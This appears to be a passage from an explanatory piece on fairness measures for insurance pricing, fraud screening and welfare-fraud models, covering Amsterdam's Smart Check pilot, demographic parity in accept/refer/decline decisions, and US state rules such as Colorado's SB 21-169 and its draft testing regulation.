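States can keep their own disparate-impact rules, and New Jersey has a new one. The Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down in September 2026. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law bars. This conflict would be serious if lenders could comply only by setting different thresholds by race. It is less serious if a lender can justify its score, or can find another model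 that predicts repayment about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

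## Insurance and fraud screening, where a positive prediction is bad news

Insurers and benefit agencies usually code their models the opposite way from the lender in the examples. Their positive class is the event they want to avoid, such as a claim or fraud, so a positive prediction leads to a refusal, a higher premium or an investigation, and a negative prediction is the good outcome for the customer or claimant. In Charpentier's life insurance example, the outcome is 1 if the customer dies, and a higher score means a higher chance of death.

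Treating the bad outcome as the positive class swaps the TPR and the TNR, so the effect of parity looks reversed. If the lender with four score bands coded default as positive, moving to parity would lower group B's TPR from 87.5% to 67.5% and raise its TNR from 68.8% to 88.8%.

Comparing a study that codes the bad event as 1 with the lending results requires swapping the TPR with the TNR, swapping the two predictive values, and subtracting the base rate and the positive-prediction rate from 100%. The word "favoured" also needs checking, because Charpentier uses it for the group less likely to suffer the event, whatever its social position.

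Equal opportunity also has a different meaning in fraud detection than in lending, where equal TPRs protect good borrowers. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) explain in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* that equal TPRs in fraud detection mean men and women who file fraudulent claims are equally likely to be caught, while honest men and women may be treated differently. Equal TNRs, which they call predictive equality, protect honest claimants equally. Similarly, a minimum positive-prediction rate guarantees each group some loans in lending, but some investigations in fraud detection.

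Ruf and Detyniecki, who work for the insurer AXA, invented a set of claims to show what demographic parity permits. Men file 36 claims and women 27, and a third of each group's claims are fraudulent. The model flags a third of each group's claims, so it satisfies parity. Among women it flags 6 of the 9 frauds and 3 of the 18 honest claims, but among men it flags only 3 of the 12 frauds, along with 9 of the 24 honest claims. Flagging a third of the men's claims at random would catch 4 frauds on average, so the model does worse than chance for men. Because the base rates are equal, the insurer could satisfy both parity and equalised odds with a model that judged men's claims as well as women's.

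### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam tried to make Smart Check, its model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, fair by a measure other than demographic parity. Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, but a flag did not itself reject anyone. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject more of those it investigated. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examined the model using figures the city computed on its own records.

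The model was trained on past investigations and used 15 features, none of which was nationality or gender. The table shows its first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
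| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (the false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Worth investigating (the base rate) | 47% | 60% |
| Flagged, as a share of those worth investigating (the TPR) | 44% | 59% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on three of the four published measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the false-positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It did not try to equalise the share of applicants flagged, which would have been demographic parity.

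The false-positive share is practical to measure because an agency needs to check only the people it flagged, but it doesn't measure the risk an honest applicant faces. It equals the false-positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that is not worth investigating, and in these records that share is smaller among non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false-positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an honest Dutch applicant.

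The measure also depends on the labels, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers too readily judged non-Dutch applications worth investigating, some wrong flags would count as correct, and the non-Dutch false-positive share would look too low. When there is no trustworthy record of the true outcome, Ruf and Detyniecki recommend measures that don't use it, such as parity.

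To correct the first version, the city reweighted its training examples. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. It did the reverse for the remaining applications. Such weights bring the two groups' base rates closer together in the training data, so they also push a model towards demographic parity.

The correction worked on the city's chosen measure, the false-positive share. Applicants with non-Western nationalities had been almost twice as likely as other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and afterwards the two groups' shares were nearly equal. But Lighthouse found that the gap between these groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents, who were already wrongly flagged more often, and other applicants also grew substantially.

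From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. Investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. Lighthouse suspects the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, whereas the old manual process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A higher threshold would have cut investigations, but a low threshold wouldn't explain why the bias reversed.

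The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists the tool, under the name *Researchworthiness*, as out of use. Lighthouse had to rely on the city's calculations, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures deserve little weight.

A model that is far from satisfying any of the fairness criteria can often improve on several at once, even though the theorems show that it cannot close all the gaps exactly. When the lender in the earlier example began to close its approval gap, for instance, its TPR gap narrowed too. Lighthouse therefore goes too far in concluding that the side effects were mathematically guaranteed, on the grounds that base rates differed and reducing one gap must widen another.

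### Accept, refer or decline

An insurer can often accept an application, decline it, or refer it to a human underwriter if it is doubtful. With more than two possible decisions, demographic parity has to hold for each of them, as *Fair Active Learning* (2021) sets out. Otherwise an insurer could accept the same share of two groups but refer the rest of one group and decline the rest of the other.

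Suppose an insurer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and sorts them into low, medium and high risk bands, with a 5%, 15% and 30% chance of a claim. Judging by risk alone, it accepts the low band, refers the medium band and declines the high band. Under demographic parity, it accepts, refers and declines the same total numbers of applicants, but gives each group the same share of each decision.

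| | Accept | Refer | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, by risk alone | 700 low | 200 medium | 100 high |
| Group A, under parity | 550 low | 150 low, 100 medium | 100 medium, 100 high |
| Group B, by risk alone | 400 low | 300 medium | 300 high |
| Group B, under parity | 400 low, 150 medium | 150 medium, 100 high | 200 high |

A medium-risk applicant may now be declined in group A but is accepted or referred in group B. If "will claim" is the positive class, and referrals and refusals both count as positive predictions, group A's TPR rises from 63% to 71% and its TNR falls from 73% to 58%. Group B's TPR falls from 87% to 73% and its TNR rises from 45% to 60%. Group A faces the stricter rule, as it did in lending, but here the stricter rule raises its TPR.

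Parity can raise premiums even for customers whom the insurer would have accepted anyway. Suppose a claim costs €10,000 on average and all accepted customers pay the same premium. If the insurer selects by risk alone, 55 of the 1,100 accepted customers would claim, and a premium of €500 covers the cost. Under parity, 70 would claim, and the premium has to rise to €636. If a rival without a parity rule still charges €500, the low-risk customers have a reason to leave. If they all left, the remaining 150 medium-risk customers would have to pay €1,500 each.

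This spiral is called adverse selection, and an insurer can avoid it by charging riskier customers more. The medium-risk customers in group B would then pay €1,500 from the start, and the low-risk customers would still pay €500. But an offer of cover at a price the applicant can't afford still counts as an acceptance, so a parity test on underwriting decisions can miss a disparity in premiums.

### Equal premiums

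A premium can take many values, so parity in pricing requires more than equal shares of yes and no decisions across groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) defines statistical parity as the same distribution of prices in every group. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) uses a weaker version that requires only equal average premiums. If everyone in group A pays €500, while half of group B pays €200 and the other half €800, the averages are equal but the distributions differ.

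Both versions ignore differences in risk, so when groups differ in risk, the lower-risk group subsidises the others. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* warns that an insurer may become less competitive and suffer adverse selection. It gives Irish private health insurance, where everyone on the same plan pays the same premium whatever their health, as an example of a working system. That system relies on risk equalisation, which compensates insurers whose customers cost more to cover, and the market-wide result may be less fair if the scheme is weak. Equal prices within each plan also don't guarantee equal average premiums across groups, since one group may buy more expensive plans than another.

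The EU's unisex-premium rule differs from demographic parity, though the two are often confused. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down, with effect from 21 December 2012, an exemption that let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums. The ruling removed sex as a reason for a price difference but did not require men and women to pay the same on average.

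Suppose a car insurer charges €400 for low mileage and €800 for high mileage, and 70% of men but only 30% of women drive high mileages. Sex plays no part in the tariff, yet men pay €680 on average and women €520. The insurer could equalise the averages with separate tariffs for men and women, but the ruling forbids this. It could instead ignore mileage and charge everyone the overall average, which is €600 if it insures equal numbers of men and women, but low-mileage drivers would then pay €200 more. Charpentier notes a related tension in the law between each person's right to equal treatment as an individual and insurers' aim of equality within groups on the basis of averages.

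Some critics think equal premiums can be unfair. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* argues that customers get the expected payout from insurance. If men claim more than women and both pay the same premium, men get more for their money, which it counts as indirect discrimination against women. It proposes that a given premium should buy the same expected payout in every group, a criterion called sufficiency. When base rates differ between groups, prices that satisfy sufficiency and track risk closely will usually violate demographic parity.

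A parity rule can also restrict some companies in a market more than others. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* describes two companies, only one of which could use a certain rating factor under such a rule, although the pricing problem seems free of discrimination. This can happen when the factor is linked to group membership among one company's customers but not the other's. The paper concludes that parity may be too restrictive for insurance pricing.

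*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) tested Illinois insurance data for conditional demographic parity, which compares premiums among policyholders who are alike in specified respects. At companies that failed the test, minority policyholders paid $34 to $158 a year too much. These amounts don't measure what removing the disparity would cost insurers or their other customers.

A second test looked for rating variables that act as proxies for race, such as occupation, zip code or credit attributes. It flagged no companies with the usual variance formula and 17 with a corrected one. An audit can therefore clear a whole market because it uses a statistical shortcut. The parity disparities were large enough to show up under both standard-error formulas the researchers tried.

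### What regulators require

Colorado has gone further than most US states towards testing insurers' models by group, but it has not adopted a test. The state's *Senate Bill 21-169*, signed in July 2021, bans unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability and several other traits in marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims. For models that use outside data, such as credit scores or purchasing habits, it defines unfair discrimination as a disproportionately negative outcome that "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs. The act does not require parity, since an insurer may have unequal approval rates or premiums if differences in risk account for them.

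The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) sets out how insurers must oversee such models. It first covered life insurers and, since 15 October 2025, has also covered private car and health insurers. They must keep an inventory of their models, make senior managers accountable for them, monitor them for drift and take responsibility for what their vendors supply. They must also describe the quantitative tests they run to meet the Division's requirements, although the Division hasn't set those requirements yet.

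In September 2023 the Division published a draft of those requirements for life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* comes close to demographic parity with a tolerance, and works in three steps:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address.
2. It compares the approval rates of Hispanic, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with those of white applicants. It may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
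3. If a difference is statistically significant and at least five percentage points, it looks for the outside variables responsible. It fits one model of its decisions without race and one with it, and any outside variable whose coefficient changes counts as unfairly discriminatory.

A separate test applies the same approach to premiums per $1,000 of cover, with a 5% tolerance. Read literally, the last step is much stricter than the act, because adding race to a model will change almost every coefficient at least slightly, and the draft makes no exception for a variable that predicts deaths well.

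The estimates of race are another weakness. The law firm Debevoise warns in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) that they would add a significant error rate. Mistakes tend to make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups together. Suppose an insurer approves 80% of white applicants and 72% of Black applicants, and a fifth of the people it assigns to each group belong to the other. The eight-point gap then appears as 4.8 points, which is small enough that the insurer needs no further tests.

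The draft never became a rule. In October 2025 the Colorado Division of Insurance told life insurers in *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* that they did not have to describe any testing in their reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but would have to in later reports. The Division reissued the bulletin in June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now also covers car and health insurers and lasts until the Division adopts a testing rule for each line of business.

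New York's financial regulator issued a circular letter in July 2024 that asks insurers to check for unlawful discrimination regularly and whenever they change a system, but it leaves the choice of method more open. A law-firm summary on JD Supra lists the adverse impact ratio, which compares groups' rates of favourable outcomes, among the measures insurers may use. That ratio is a lenient test for fraud screening because insurers clear most claims in every group, so it stays near 1 even if an insurer flags one group twice as often as another. Insurers need not collect new data on protected traits, and the tests apply only to groups for which they have data or can reasonably estimate it, according to the National Law Review.

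Other regulators are still working out what to ask for. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that California's insurance department is surveying insurers, with replies due on 30 December. The department will also hold a workshop on 15 December on fairness, transparency and other safeguards before deciding whether new rules are necessary. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators, is widening a pilot programme for evaluating insurers' AI (Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*). Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (2026) covers a proposal made in early December.
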